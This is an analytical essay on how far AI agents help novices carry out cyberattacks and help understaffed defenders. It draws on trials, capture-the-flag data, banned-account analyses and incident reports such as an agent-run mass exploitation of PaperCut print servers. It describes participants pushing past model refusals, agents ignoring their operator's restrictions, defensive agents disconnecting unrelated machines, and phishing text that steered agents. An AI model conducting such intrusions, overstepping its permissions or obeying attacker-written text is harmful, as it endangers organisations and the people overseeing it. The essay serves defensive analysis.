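The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND, a research organization, to measure how much AI helps people below expert level carry out cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes the randomized trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The 157 participants ranged from novices to technical people, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Half could use AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI. Participants were asked to complete three attack chains, in which each step prepares the next. The chains involved working with networks, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

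AI access made little measurable difference to how many people completed the chains, and the estimated gains were generally not statistically significant. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants.

The trial could have missed a real effect of AI. Suppose that half of the participants were novices, with about 39 novices in each group, and that roughly half of the novices finished the easiest chain. The 95% margin of error for the difference between the groups would be about 22 percentage points, so the trial couldn't reliably distinguish an 18-point effect from no effect. On the harder chains, almost everybody in both groups failed, so completion rates can't show whether AI got people any closer to the end.

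Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift because AI seems to have given people the basic knowledge or motivation to keep going more than it helped with every later step. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) describes much the same benefit for a computer science student new to hacking, but the student was the only participant and one of the study's two authors.

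Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. These differences weren't significant either, and they are hard to interpret because they leave out everyone who failed. If AI helped some slower people finish, their times would have raised the AI group's average, and the comparison would understate how much AI sped up any given person.

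The models' safeguards caused some delay. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those, about a fifth of the AI group, needed three or more follow-ups.

### The same tasks with an agent

A few months later, RAND's researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total model cost of less than $20. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

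| | Trial | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Who carried out the attack | People, half of them with AI advice | An agent, with light supervision |
| AI models | From 2025 | Available in April 2026 |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Harder chains | Almost nobody finished | Solved |
| Comparison group | Yes | No |

The later study used newer models and had the AI carry out the attack instead of advising a person. A novice who uses a chatbot has to describe the situation, understand the answer, carry it out correctly, notice which part of the result matters, and report it back. Suppose an attack takes 20 such exchanges and the novice gets each one right 90% of the time. Without a chance to recover from mistakes, the novice would finish only 12% of the time, even if all the advice was perfect. An agent avoids these losses because it reads the results itself.

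*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis et al., 2026) describes a university hacking competition in which 41 competitors were given an AI assistant, and analyzes the 2,299 messages in their chats. Autonomous agents attempted the same 17 new challenges over the same 24 hours. The best agent would have come second overall, at a cost of about $96. Among the human competitors, poor prompts and missing context often limited progress more than the model's reasoning did. Experts gave the assistant technical details, while many novices just asked again and hoped for a better answer.

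The agents ran at the same time as the people, so newer models can't fully explain the agents' lead, although the assistant may not have offered exactly the same models. The second-place result somewhat overstates the agents' performance, because it is the best of 12 combinations of agent software and model. With weaker models, all the agents did about equally badly, however good their software was. Letting the AI act therefore seems to help a lot only once the model is good enough, and RAND's participants might not have done much better with a 2025 model in an agent.

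Some experts at the competition used the assistant well, and so did a few beginners. People who knew little about hacking but had used AI for security problems before reached competitive scores, while people with moderate hacking knowledge and little AI experience solved few challenges. The groups were tiny and participants rated their own expertise, but skill with AI can plausibly replace some security skill, and AI skill is probably much quicker to acquire.

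Novices can also replace some skill with money by paying to run an agent for longer. In tests on simulated networks, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found gains of up to 59% when the agent could process ten times as much text, and the operator needed no particular technical ability to get them.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that novices can probably exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". Their result supports this for systems that nobody is watching but doesn't demonstrate it, because the people supervising Claude Code were researchers who knew that each challenge had a solution and could recognize progress. They left technical hints out of their prompts, but a novice would also have to choose a target and notice when the agent was making no progress.

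In one case, a model also built on a different model's earlier progress against the same target, which made the attack faster and cheaper. Some of the low cost may therefore reflect work done in earlier runs. Sperisen and colleagues warn that an agent could quickly exploit a system whose owner hasn't fully cleaned up after an earlier break-in. This is a danger for a school whose administrator removes one malicious program and has no time to look for others.

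### Competitions with hundreds of teams

Hack The Box, a training platform for hackers, has data on far more people. Its *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 human-only teams. In November 2025, all the teams had 72 hours to attempt the same 36 challenges. The table shows the AI teams' results as a multiple of the human-only teams'.

| Teams compared | Challenges solved | Speed |
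|---|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 25% of each group | 2.84 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 4.1 times |

AI teams had their largest speed advantage over human teams among the highest-ranked teams, but their largest advantage in challenges solved came when all teams were compared. If rank reflects experience, AI mostly makes experts faster and lets beginners solve problems they otherwise couldn't. The best human team still solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32.

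Rank is a poor measure of experience here because Hack The Box ranked teams by how they did in this competition, so a beginner with an excellent agent would count as elite. The top 5% of the AI group was only six teams. The speed figure for the whole field is uncertain, since Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that AI teams were slightly slower on average. Hack The Box found that the lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams, often because their agents got stuck in loops.

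The size of the AI teams' overall advantage depends on how it is calculated. Hack The Box divided the AI teams' success rate on each challenge by the human teams' rate, then averaged the ratios. Suppose AI teams solve one challenge 40% of the time and human teams 20%, a ratio of 2, while on another the rates are 4% and 0.5%, a ratio of 8. The average ratio is 5, although the AI teams solve only about twice as many challenges overall. Many human teams also solved nothing. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, AI teams solved 27% of the challenges and human teams 16%, a ratio of 1.7.

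Above all, teams weren't randomly assigned to use AI. People entered the AI side because they had an agent and wanted to try it, and some had built their own. In *Neurogrid CTF*, 0ca (2025) describes coming fifth with a self-built agent that found 38 of the 45 flags. 0ca solved nothing by hand, and only started the agents and prompted them to continue when they stopped early. Building a competitive hacking agent takes skills a novice doesn't have, even if running one this way seems not to. The comparison therefore can't separate the agents' contribution from that of their unusually capable owners.

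Strong teams also seem to adopt agents first. At a larger Hack The Box event in 2026, 17 of the top 25 teams used agents, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. Only 54 teams overall had registered one.

Better evidence on beginners comes from picoCTF, a competition that Carnegie Mellon University runs mainly for students. Kearns, Jones and colleagues compared six years of its results in *Skill or Shortcut?* (2026). In most years up to 2024, between 20% and 26% of active first-time participants solved at least one hard challenge, but nearly half did in 2026. Among US middle and high school teams, the share rose from about one in five to one half in one year.

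Kearns and colleagues couldn't see who used AI, and the organizers may have set somewhat easier challenges in 2026, but AI is by far the most likely cause of the change. The change was abrupt, and at the same time the median time before anyone solved a hard challenge fell from around 40 minutes to 5. The logs also show automated scanning, and wrong answers arriving faster than a person could have sent them.

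Teachers have reason to worry that these students got answers without learning how to find them. But a criminal can also break into a school's server without learning how, so the students' scores are the relevant measure of what agents do for attackers. Together with RAND's follow-up, the picoCTF results make it likely that agents now let beginners complete technical tasks they couldn't before, at least on systems without defenders.

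### What banned users asked for

Anthropic analyzed how real attackers used its models by matching the activity of accounts it had banned for malicious use to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' techniques. Part of the analysis appeared in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). According to Munera's *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), it covers 793 accounts active between March 2025 and February 2026.

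The median account sought help with 15 different techniques, and a few with 40 or 50. Most of the techniques were well known. The median technique was already used by 55 known malicious programs, and fewer than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware observations involved a technique with one or no known examples. Munera reports that Anthropic rated under 1% of the accounts, or at most seven, as high or critical risk.

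These figures are good evidence that few of these attackers used AI to invent new kinds of attack. They are weaker evidence about low-skill attackers, because a well-known technique can still be new to the person using it. A teenager who gets an agent to steal passwords by a well-known method has gained a great deal, but the attack would count as ordinary in this analysis. The teenager could perhaps have downloaded one of the 55 existing programs instead, but would have had to find it, trust it and make it work on a particular target.

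In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic later extended the analysis to 832 accounts and one more month. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. About two thirds of the accounts used AI to develop malware. Only 54, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, which is getting from one compromised computer to others on the same network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, nearly ten points above the average for all accounts.

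The score adds up an attacker's threat profile, the help the model gave and the actual or possible harm, so an account can score fairly high without a known victim. Guru and colleagues note that better detection may also explain part of the rise, and they included only accounts with enough detail to analyze. The rise from 33% to 56% is thus a sign that attackers were trying more dangerous things with AI, but it doesn't measure how many succeeded.

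Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least-skilled users sought help with about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled with about 20. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. Anthropic takes this as a sign that AI now does technical work for people who couldn't do it themselves.

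That may be right, but there are other explanations. Anthropic had to judge each user's skill from what the user did on its platform, and errors in that judgment would weaken any correlation. Experts may also ask for little because they need little help. And asking for help with 16 techniques is much easier than using them all successfully.

These data end before the launch of Claude Mythos Preview, which makes them old for such a fast-moving subject. Verizon warned in its report that the assessment might be obsolete, according to News Times' *AI related data breaches surging Verizon report says* (2026).

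### The PaperCut campaign

The best-documented mass attack with AI agents began on August 31, 2026, and targeted PaperCut, software that schools and other organizations use to manage printing. Two security companies reconstructed the campaign. GreyNoise, which runs a network of sensors that attract attacks, had been tracking the attacker's server since early July. Blackpoint Cyber found the same server while investigating an attack, along with a directory of working files that the attacker had left open to the internet.

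PaperCut published an advisory about two flaws on August 27. Four days later, at 14:44 UTC, the attacker created an empty workspace and downloaded the advisory and the software versions from before and after the fix. Within about 70 minutes, the agents were comparing the two versions and developing exploits. Some agents then built a small private network with a vulnerable PaperCut server to practice on, while others assembled lists of possible victims.

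The first break-in, at an organization in Australia, came at 18:39, just under four hours after the start. By 21:00 the attacker had full domain control there, meaning administrator rights over the whole network's accounts and computers. With these rights, an intruder can usually lock or copy nearly all of an organization's data.

The mass attack started the next morning. Hundreds of agents broke into at least 11 organizations in the first 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the afternoon of September 2, they had compromised at least 440 PaperCut servers belonging to 395 identified organizations in 48 countries. A person spending one hour on each organization would have needed about ten working weeks.

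The agents used the harness of OpenAI's Codex with an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, not with OpenAI's own models. An AI company can ban an account and train its models to refuse malicious requests, but it can't withdraw an open-weight model that attackers have already downloaded.

Getting into the print server was much easier than taking over the organization. The attacker collected login details from 280 of the 440 servers but gained full domain control at only 12 organizations, or 3% of those identified. Those takeovers took between 5 and 144 minutes, including one at a US high school that took seven minutes.

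Ordinary defenses probably account for part of the difference. Cloudflare's firewall service stopped at least one attempt, and security software on some victims' machines blocked the attacker's programs. But GreyNoise reports that the attacker didn't follow up on every break-in right away, so some of the other 383 organizations may have been lucky. The count of twelve was current at GreyNoise's last observation and could have grown later.

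Schools and universities were hit hardest, with 204 of the compromised servers and 7 of the 12 full takeovers. GreyNoise thinks this reflects who buys PaperCut rather than a decision to attack schools. This fits the earlier argument that small organizations become worth targeting when attacks take little effort.

GreyNoise couldn't tell whether the attacker meant to steal data, demand ransoms or sell the access to other criminals. The harm from the campaign is therefore unknown, and many of the 395 break-ins may not have led to serious losses.

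### How much the attacker had to know

Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* shows most clearly how the agents and the person directing them divided the work. The agents kept notes of what they had finished, what was blocking them and what to try next, so a later session could continue where an earlier one stopped. On September 1 they sorted 291 failed attempts by cause, and the attacker's software was then changed to deal with particular problems. When the person interrupted a slow scan, the agents noted how to make the next one faster.

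Blackpoint Cyber found that the attack used familiar techniques throughout. It judged that AI mainly reduced the human effort needed to research, debug and repeat the attack. It saw no sign that AI had discovered a zero-day, chosen hundreds of victims and compromised them without human involvement.

The person in charge was probably not a beginner. GreyNoise had seen attacks from the same server on several other companies' products in the previous two months, and the attacker reused a list from earlier campaigns of countries to avoid. The attacker also practiced on a private network before attacking real victims, which suggests experience, although an agent could have proposed it.

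Other details look careless. The attacker left the working files where anyone could read them, and the agents ignored some of their restrictions. The attacker had told them to avoid 28 countries, including Russia, China and Brazil, but 20 of the 440 compromised servers were in countries on that list, according to GreyNoise's figures.

On balance, PaperCut is a case of an experienced attacker who became much faster. It is still relevant to novices because the agents did most of the work that used to require technical skill, from comparing the two versions to repairing their own programs. The files don't show which decisions the person made. If the important decisions were to pick a recently patched product and keep going after failures, a determined beginner could make them too. But a beginner would have made much less progress if the person had to correct the agents' technical judgment many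 times a day.

### Other attacks run largely by AI

A more capable operator, a state-sponsored group, ran the espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025. The group used Claude Code to scout targets, break in, steal credentials and decide what to do next, with human input at only a few important moments. Guru and colleagues report that the group compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. They gave it the maximum risk score of 100, although it used only 30 techniques and dozens of medium-risk users each used about as many.

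The group stood out for the software it built around the model, which connected the stages of an attack so that the AI could run them in sequence. Building this took skill, so the case is another example of skilled people doing more. But once someone publishes or sells such a system, others can use it without understanding how it works. Less than a year later, the PaperCut attacker could rely largely on a ready-made harness and publicly available programs.

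A solo operator in China had much less success with AI. The operator, a self-described security researcher, used a messaging app to instruct a DeepSeek model to look for vulnerable systems and attack them. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied the operator's files after the operator's agent accidentally made them public.

In a session in May 2026, the agent found 84 installations of one program, but only one was vulnerable, and that one didn't use the setting the exploit needed. The agent gave up on that program, compared ten kinds of software and chose one with about 647,000 installations. It checked roughly 40 of them and found three running vulnerable versions, but failed again because the pages it needed were behind a login. Meanwhile, using manual attacks, the operator took data from three organizations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

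This is a rare case in which the same person attacked with and without an autonomous agent, and the agent did worse. The comparison is imperfect because the targets were different and the operator may have used Codex to help prepare the manual attacks. Unit 42 argues that the agent came close and would have succeeded against systems with weaker settings. But this operator could fall back on manual hacking, while an unskilled person with the same agent would have had no victims that day.

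In May 2026, Google reported that criminals had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit. Zero-day attacks used to require rare expertise or enough money to buy the exploit. If the criminals lacked that expertise, the case would be stronger evidence of uplift than PaperCut, where a published fix showed the agents where to look. But the existence of an exploit doesn't show how much its developers knew, and people who look for zero-days are more likely than most criminals to have some training.

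None of these cases clearly involves an attacker who had no relevant skill and succeeded because of AI. The operators in the espionage, PaperCut and Unit 42 cases all seem to have had at least some skill, and AI increased the number of targets they could try to attack.

### Why novices may be missing from the record

Unskilled attackers could be using agents in large numbers without appearing in reports like these, because security companies mostly write up campaigns that are large or technically interesting. Suppose that 200 skilled and 1,800 unskilled people use agents in attacks, and that 10% of the skilled and 0.5% of the unskilled run a campaign that a company writes up. Skilled people would then account for 20 of the 29 published cases, or 69%, but only 10% of the attackers.

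Chance discoveries also skew the record toward careless attackers. The detailed accounts of PaperCut and the solo operator exist because both attackers exposed their files. More careful attackers would leave investigators with only the victims' logs, which often can't show whether a person or an agent sent a command. AI-run attacks may therefore be more common than the known cases suggest, and the people behind them may be more competent.

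Anthropic can read what banned users asked Claude to do, but it usually can't tell whether the attack worked or what the same people did with other models. It also can't analyze attackers it failed to notice. As attackers move to open-weight models on their own machines, any AI company's records will cover less of what they do.

The companies also have commercial interests. GreyNoise, Blackpoint Cyber and Unit 42 sell protection against such attacks, and frightening accounts of AI help them sell it. Unit 42, for example, writes that the agent did "hundreds of hours" of manual analysis in minutes, but gives no measurement of how long a person would have taken. Anthropic has reason to show that it catches misuse and that its models are powerful. The reported facts may still be accurate, and in the PaperCut case two companies independently described much the same campaign. But these interests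 are a reason to trust the companies' counts and timelines more than their claims about what the attackers could not have done before.

Claims of uplift are the hardest to check, because uplift is the difference between what an attacker achieves with AI and what the same attacker would have achieved without it. Incident reports describe only what happened, so measuring that difference requires an experiment. Nobody has yet published a randomized trial in which novices used current agents. Sperisen and colleagues recommend that such tests include active defenders who can notice an attack and respond. For a school, the most informative test would give a novice an agent and a few days to attack, with one busy administrator defending.

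## What automation does for understaffed defenders

An administrator who defends a network can spend much of the week on alerts. Security software monitors computers, email and network traffic, and raises an alert when activity, such as twenty failed logins in a minute, matches a rule. Someone then has to decide whether an attack caused the alert. If so, they investigate how far the intruder got, contain the attack by cutting off the affected computers and accounts, and restore the damaged systems.

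Most alerts are harmless, but confirming that takes work. SANS's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a sponsored paper, calculates that an organization with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 full-time analysts to spend ten minutes on each. Many organizations get far fewer. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a median of about 100 a day, based on a survey of 250 people for Prophet Security, which sells AI for this work. At ten minutes each, 100 alerts would still take almost 17 hours a day, which is full-time work for slightly more than two people.

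Security teams that can't keep up leave alerts unread. SANS estimates that nearly half of alerts go uninvestigated. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), overloaded analysts switch off whole categories of alerts or read only those the software rates as severe, which makes it easier for attackers to go undetected.

### How much time agents save

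Microsoft's earlier studies found that chat assistants made security work faster and more accurate. Its later trial, reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), tested an agent that judges whether suspicious emails reported by employees are malicious. In the trial, 167 professional analysts each sorted 25 real emails. One group worked without the agent, and another saw the emails in the agent's order, with its verdicts and reasons. A third group saw the same order without knowing that an agent had chosen it.

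Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. About 83% of the gain came from skipping emails the agent had judged harmless, which Microsoft's product closes without review. But the 6.5 figure comes from a set of 93 emails on which the agent made no mistakes. Bono also calculated a less favorable case, in which one email in five is malicious, the agent misses 20% of the malicious emails, and 20% of its warnings are false. Analysts with the agent would then find 3.1 times as many malicious emails per minute.

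In that case, the agent flags 80% of the malicious emails and analysts confirm 88% of those, so together they catch 0.8 × 0.88 = 70%. Analysts without the agent caught 79%. The difference was 4 percentage points when adjusted for experience and was not statistically significant, but the trial does not show that an imperfect agent catches as many malicious emails as people do.

People could also check the emails that the agent cleared, but knowing its verdict makes them less careful. They missed 46% of the malicious emails that it had wrongly cleared, compared with 17% in the group without the agent. Bono concludes that such checks aren't worth the time. The checks would still raise the total share of malicious emails caught from 70% to about 81%, but people would have to read all the harmless emails again, which would use up most of the time saved.

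In a second randomized trial, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry association, gave 148 participants two alerts to investigate, one about cloud storage and one about failed logins. Those who used a product from Dropzone AI, which supported the study, finished 45% faster on the first and 61% faster on the second. According to the association's press release, they were also 22% and 29% more accurate. But Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes Beyond the Hype* (2025) gives the accuracy scores as 97% against 86% on the first alert and 85% against 81% on the second, or improvements of only 13% and 5%. The time savings are the same in both accounts, so they deserve more trust.

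Both trials tested people with security experience, which many small organizations lack. In *ContextBuddy* (2025), people who weren't security analysts classified alerts using software that suggested which background information to check. Their accuracy rose by 21.1% and the time they took fell by 24%. A general IT administrator could therefore benefit too, though they would probably save less time.

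Evidence from real work is more limited. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that two doctoral students built while working as analysts on a university's security team. The agent looks up each alert in the team's systems and drafts a report. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 alerts they chose themselves. Banstola and colleagues estimate that it saved the three heaviest users 30% to 50% of their time.

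That estimate is based on the analysts' recollection of how long the work used to take. One had estimated 15 minutes for a usual alert and took a median of 7.6 with the agent. Another had estimated 10 to 20 minutes and took 9.9. The third had estimated 8 minutes for routine alerts and 20 to 30 for complex ones, and took 20.6, which is no clear improvement. The recorded times include interruptions, so the true savings could be larger.

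The analysts used at least some of the agent's text in 98 of the 108 final reports, but in 34 they deleted the action it had recommended. The agent often lacked local knowledge. It marked 40 alerts as uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 came from one rule about a type of network connection students often set up on their own devices. The analysts knew this, but the agent had nowhere to look it up. There are many such facts about a school, and its administrator may be the only person who knows them.

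A small organization also can't count on having two doctoral students to build its agent. Kohgadai reports that 46% of teams that had built their own AI tools had since scrapped or replaced them. Even among better-staffed teams, casual use is more common than organized use. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 79% of respondents use AI tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. The largest groups among the 444 respondents worked in cybersecurity and banking (SANS, 2026), so the figures for schools are probably lower.

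### Attacks that agents dismiss

An agent that closes alerts quickly can also dismiss alerts about a real attack. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by replaying four days of recorded network activity that included an attack. The replay produced 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to the attack. GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, investigated every alert using five common agent designs. The best design wrongly dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst 70.2%.

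The agents often treated an empty search as evidence that nothing had happened, though they might have searched the wrong hour or the wrong computer. When their searches returned no records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. Telling the agent to check its own reasoning made matters worse. In one design, the check corrected 25 verdicts but changed 132 from right to wrong.

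Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a verdict and a second looks for weaknesses in it without seeing the first agent's reasoning. A third agent makes the decision or asks for more evidence, and it needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it to a person. With the same model, this system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and passed 18.4% of all alerts to people, or about 230 alerts, of which 218 were part of the attack.

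The result probably overstates how well the new design works, because Tsegai and colleagues developed it after studying mistakes on these same alerts. Attacks also made up 18% of the alerts, far more than on an ordinary day. Suppose a district gets 100 alerts a day and one in 1,000 comes from an attack. At the error rates in the test, the new design would miss about one of the year's 36 or so attack alerts, while the best of the five older designs would miss about 15. The new design would also pass on about 430 false alarms a year, a little over one a day, which one administrator could handle.

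A defender can miss some alerts and still detect the attack. The worst design flagged 67 of the 225 alerts, and anyone who followed up on those would have learned that something was wrong. But nearly all 225 came from noisy scanning of websites. Only two came from the attacker gaining greater control of a computer, and a careful intruder may leave no more traces than that.

Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the published tests are small. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 classified 97% to 98% of alerts correctly in two test sets, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified 89% to 96% correctly. One set contained 30 harmless alerts and five attacks, and each model missed one attack. GPT-5 still scored 97% on that set because it classified every harmless alert correctly. With only five attacks, the true miss rate could be much higher or lower than 20%.

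These errors also have to be compared with what people would have done. If nobody reads half of a school's alerts, an agent that misses 40% of the attacks among them still finds the other 60%, which would have gone unnoticed. The same agent would do harm if it replaced an analyst who read every alert carefully.

### Acting on an alert

The university's agent could look things up but couldn't change anything, so its mistakes could only waste time on an investigation. This is safe but slow, because a person has to act on what the agent finds. The PaperCut attacker's agents took full control of one US high school's network in seven minutes. An administrator who reads the alert the next morning can't prevent that, but an agent with permission to act might be able to.

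Tests suggest that agents with such permission act too readily. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models from late 2025 on 40 simulated incidents each. Each model could read logs and emails, disconnect computers, block websites and reset accounts while a simulated attacker kept advancing. All four identified the real threat when they acted, but they also took at least one wrong action, such as disconnecting a computer unrelated to the attack, in 45% to 82.5% of incidents, depending on the model.

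Waiting for more evidence reduced these mistakes but left some attackers uncontained. GPT-5.2 first acted at about the fourth of 15 steps and had the highest error rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 waited until about the eleventh step and had the lowest error rate, but it took no action to contain the attacker in 37.5% of incidents.

Attackers can also try to mislead the agent. Investigating a break-in involves reading material the attacker wrote, such as a phishing email, which can contain text meant to steer an AI system. In Barnes's simulation, crude commands rarely worked, but text that fitted the situation got the models to act on it in 15% to 25% of incidents. An attacker could shut down a school's server without breaking into it by tricking the school's own agent into disconnecting it. The study has only one author, and newer models may resist such text better, but some risk will remain as long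 as defenders have to read what attackers write.

Defenders can use an unreliable agent by limiting it to cheap actions that people can easily reverse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent disconnects 50 harmless machines for every real intruder it stops, and that each break-in it prevents would have cost $500,000. If the machines are laptops and each mistake costs $100 in lost work, stopping an intruder costs $5,000, which is well worth it. If they are important servers and each mistake costs $20,000, stopping an intruder costs $1 million, and the defender would be better off waiting for a person to decide.

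None of these studies tested restoring systems after an attack. That work depends heavily on preparation. An agent could help rebuild a server, for example, but it can't recover data that nobody backed up. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), 74% of businesses backed up their data to a cloud service, but only 25% had a formal plan for responding to an incident.

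### When being overlooked stops working

Murphy and Stone doubt that such help will reach trailing-edge organizations before they lose the protection that scarce attack labor gave them. They add that AI may make attackers harder to identify by obscuring clues that investigators look for, such as working hours and reused code. Fear of arrest would then deter fewer attackers, and more attacks would come before these organizations had learned from experience that they needed to prepare.

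An organization can take years to catch up on security even when it has money. Murphy and Stone give the example of Equifax, a credit reporting company that had a security executive, an IT department and regular audits. An internal audit found eight serious problems with how the company installed patches, and it recommended automatic patching and a proper inventory of systems. Equifax hadn't finished this work when a critical patch came out in March 2017. Its staff overlooked one old application that needed the patch, and attackers used it to take records on about 148 million Americans. If a wave of attacks led thousands of organizations to modernize at once, they would also compete for scarce security workers.

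Murphy and Stone accept that AI will help defenders. A tool that keeps an inventory of software might have found Equifax's forgotten application, and they expect AI monitoring to eventually give defenders a decisive advantage. But every organization's network is different, so somebody has to connect these tools to each one. The university's agent, for example, worked well only after people who knew the team's routines had spent months adjusting it.

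Murphy and Stone cite the 2025 edition of the UK survey as evidence that many organizations neglect basic precautions. The next edition, based on interviews between August and December 2025, shows little change except in two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

| Share of UK businesses | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Policy to install security updates within 14 days | 32% | 34% |
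| Two-factor authentication | 40% | 47% |
| Security training for staff in the past year | 19% | 19% |
| Noticed any breach or attack | 43% | 43% |
| Noticed a ransomware attack | 3% | 1% |

The first three rows support Murphy and Stone's description of weak defenses, but the last two show no sign of the surge in attacks they predict. Businesses put the median cost of their most disruptive breach at £0, and only the worst 5% of cases cost £4,000 or more. Spending little on security was therefore a reasonable gamble for a typical firm, as Murphy and Stone suggest. But the interviews ended before the strongest agents came out, and businesses can report only the attacks they noticed.

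Events since then fit the prediction better. Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* describes a July 2026 extortion attack that a language model ran from start to finish, after getting in through an unpatched internet-facing service. The PaperCut attacker broke into 395 organizations within about two days. These cases show that attacks on neglected systems can take little effort, but not how common such attacks are.

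### Help that needs no local expert

Murphy and Stone's argument is weaker for organizations that can leave most of their security to somebody else. Automatic updates are the simplest example. The UK survey asks whether a business has a policy on installing updates, so a shop whose laptops update themselves may answer no even though its software is current. The 34% figure therefore probably overstates how many businesses patch slowly. But automatic updates help much less with an old print server or a specialized portal.

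Moving such a system to the cloud lets a hosting company install its patches, as DreamHost did within a day during the PHP emergency, but the customer still has to decide who can log in and what they can see. Both alerts in the Cloud Security Alliance trial concerned cloud services, and somebody still had to investigate them. More than half of UK businesses don't report using two-factor authentication, so an attacker with a stolen password may be able to log in to a service even if it is fully patched.

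Managed security services address the shortage of people most directly. Watching a network around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or at least four full-time employees, which no school with a single administrator can afford. A provider with ten analysts could watch 100 small clients, so each client would pay for a tenth of an analyst. If agents halve the time analysts spend on each alert, the same ten people could watch 200 clients. Larger organizations already buy these services, and Crowley lists round-the-clock monitoring among the functions that security teams most often outsource.

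Outside help is common among smaller firms too. In the UK survey, 64% of small businesses and 70% of medium ones had an external cybersecurity provider, compared with 42% of large ones. The share among micro businesses, the smallest group, rose from 39% to 44% in a year. This is the best evidence that small organizations don't have to face AI-assisted attackers alone. The evidence is limited because an "external provider" could be anything from a team that monitors the network all night to a consultant who visits twice a year.

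A provider also lacks local knowledge. It wouldn't know, for example, that students at a particular university often set up their own network connections. It may also need the customer's permission to disconnect a server. Someone who breaks into the provider's systems may be able to reach many of its customers. In the UK survey, only 15% of businesses review the risks from their immediate suppliers.

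Software makers could spare their customers much of this work by selling products with fewer flaws, but customers put little pressure on them. Only 22% of UK businesses consider security to a large extent when they buy software, and 38% say it isn't a major concern because they buy from established companies. That may be sensible for a firm that can't judge code itself. Agents should also help good vendors find more flaws before release.

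Better new software doesn't fix old products, though. After the Heartbleed flaw in a widely used encryption library was disclosed in 2014, web server operators could update quickly, but owners of devices that contained the library had to wait for the manufacturer. Murphy and Stone note that some manufacturers had gone out of business, so their devices never got the update.

Insurers could require precautions such as two-factor authentication before covering a customer. In the UK, 47% of businesses have some insurance against cyber risks, but only 10% have a policy specifically for them. Most of the other insured businesses are covered under a broader policy, which may give the insurer less reason to inspect their security. Another 22% of businesses don't know whether they have cover. Insurance can also provide expertise. One person at a medium-sized wholesale or retail business said in a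 survey interview that the firm had bought a policy mainly because they worked alone and wanted professional advice.

These services shrink the group that Murphy and Stone should worry about most. A small office with self-updating laptops, hosted email and two-factor authentication needs little local expertise. A school that runs its own internet-facing servers on old software, with nobody to watch them at night, is still in much the same position they describe.

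### Who can use the best models

Some defenders get the strongest models before attackers do, as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Cisco describes a similar OpenAI program called Daybreak. Both mainly help people who find and fix software flaws, so schools benefit only indirectly.

Finding flaws, fixing them and installing the fixes can use up much of defenders' head start. Cisco cites an Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months in general ability, and the gap is similar in the AI Security Institute's cyber tests. But many of the flaws that Anthropic had reported by May still had no known patch more than five months later. The National Academies expect limits on access to help only for a while, because open-weight models spread the same abilities.

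Attackers already use such models. The PaperCut campaign used one from DeepSeek, and in July the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of a much larger model, Kimi K3. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, but an attacker can rent the hardware to run it.

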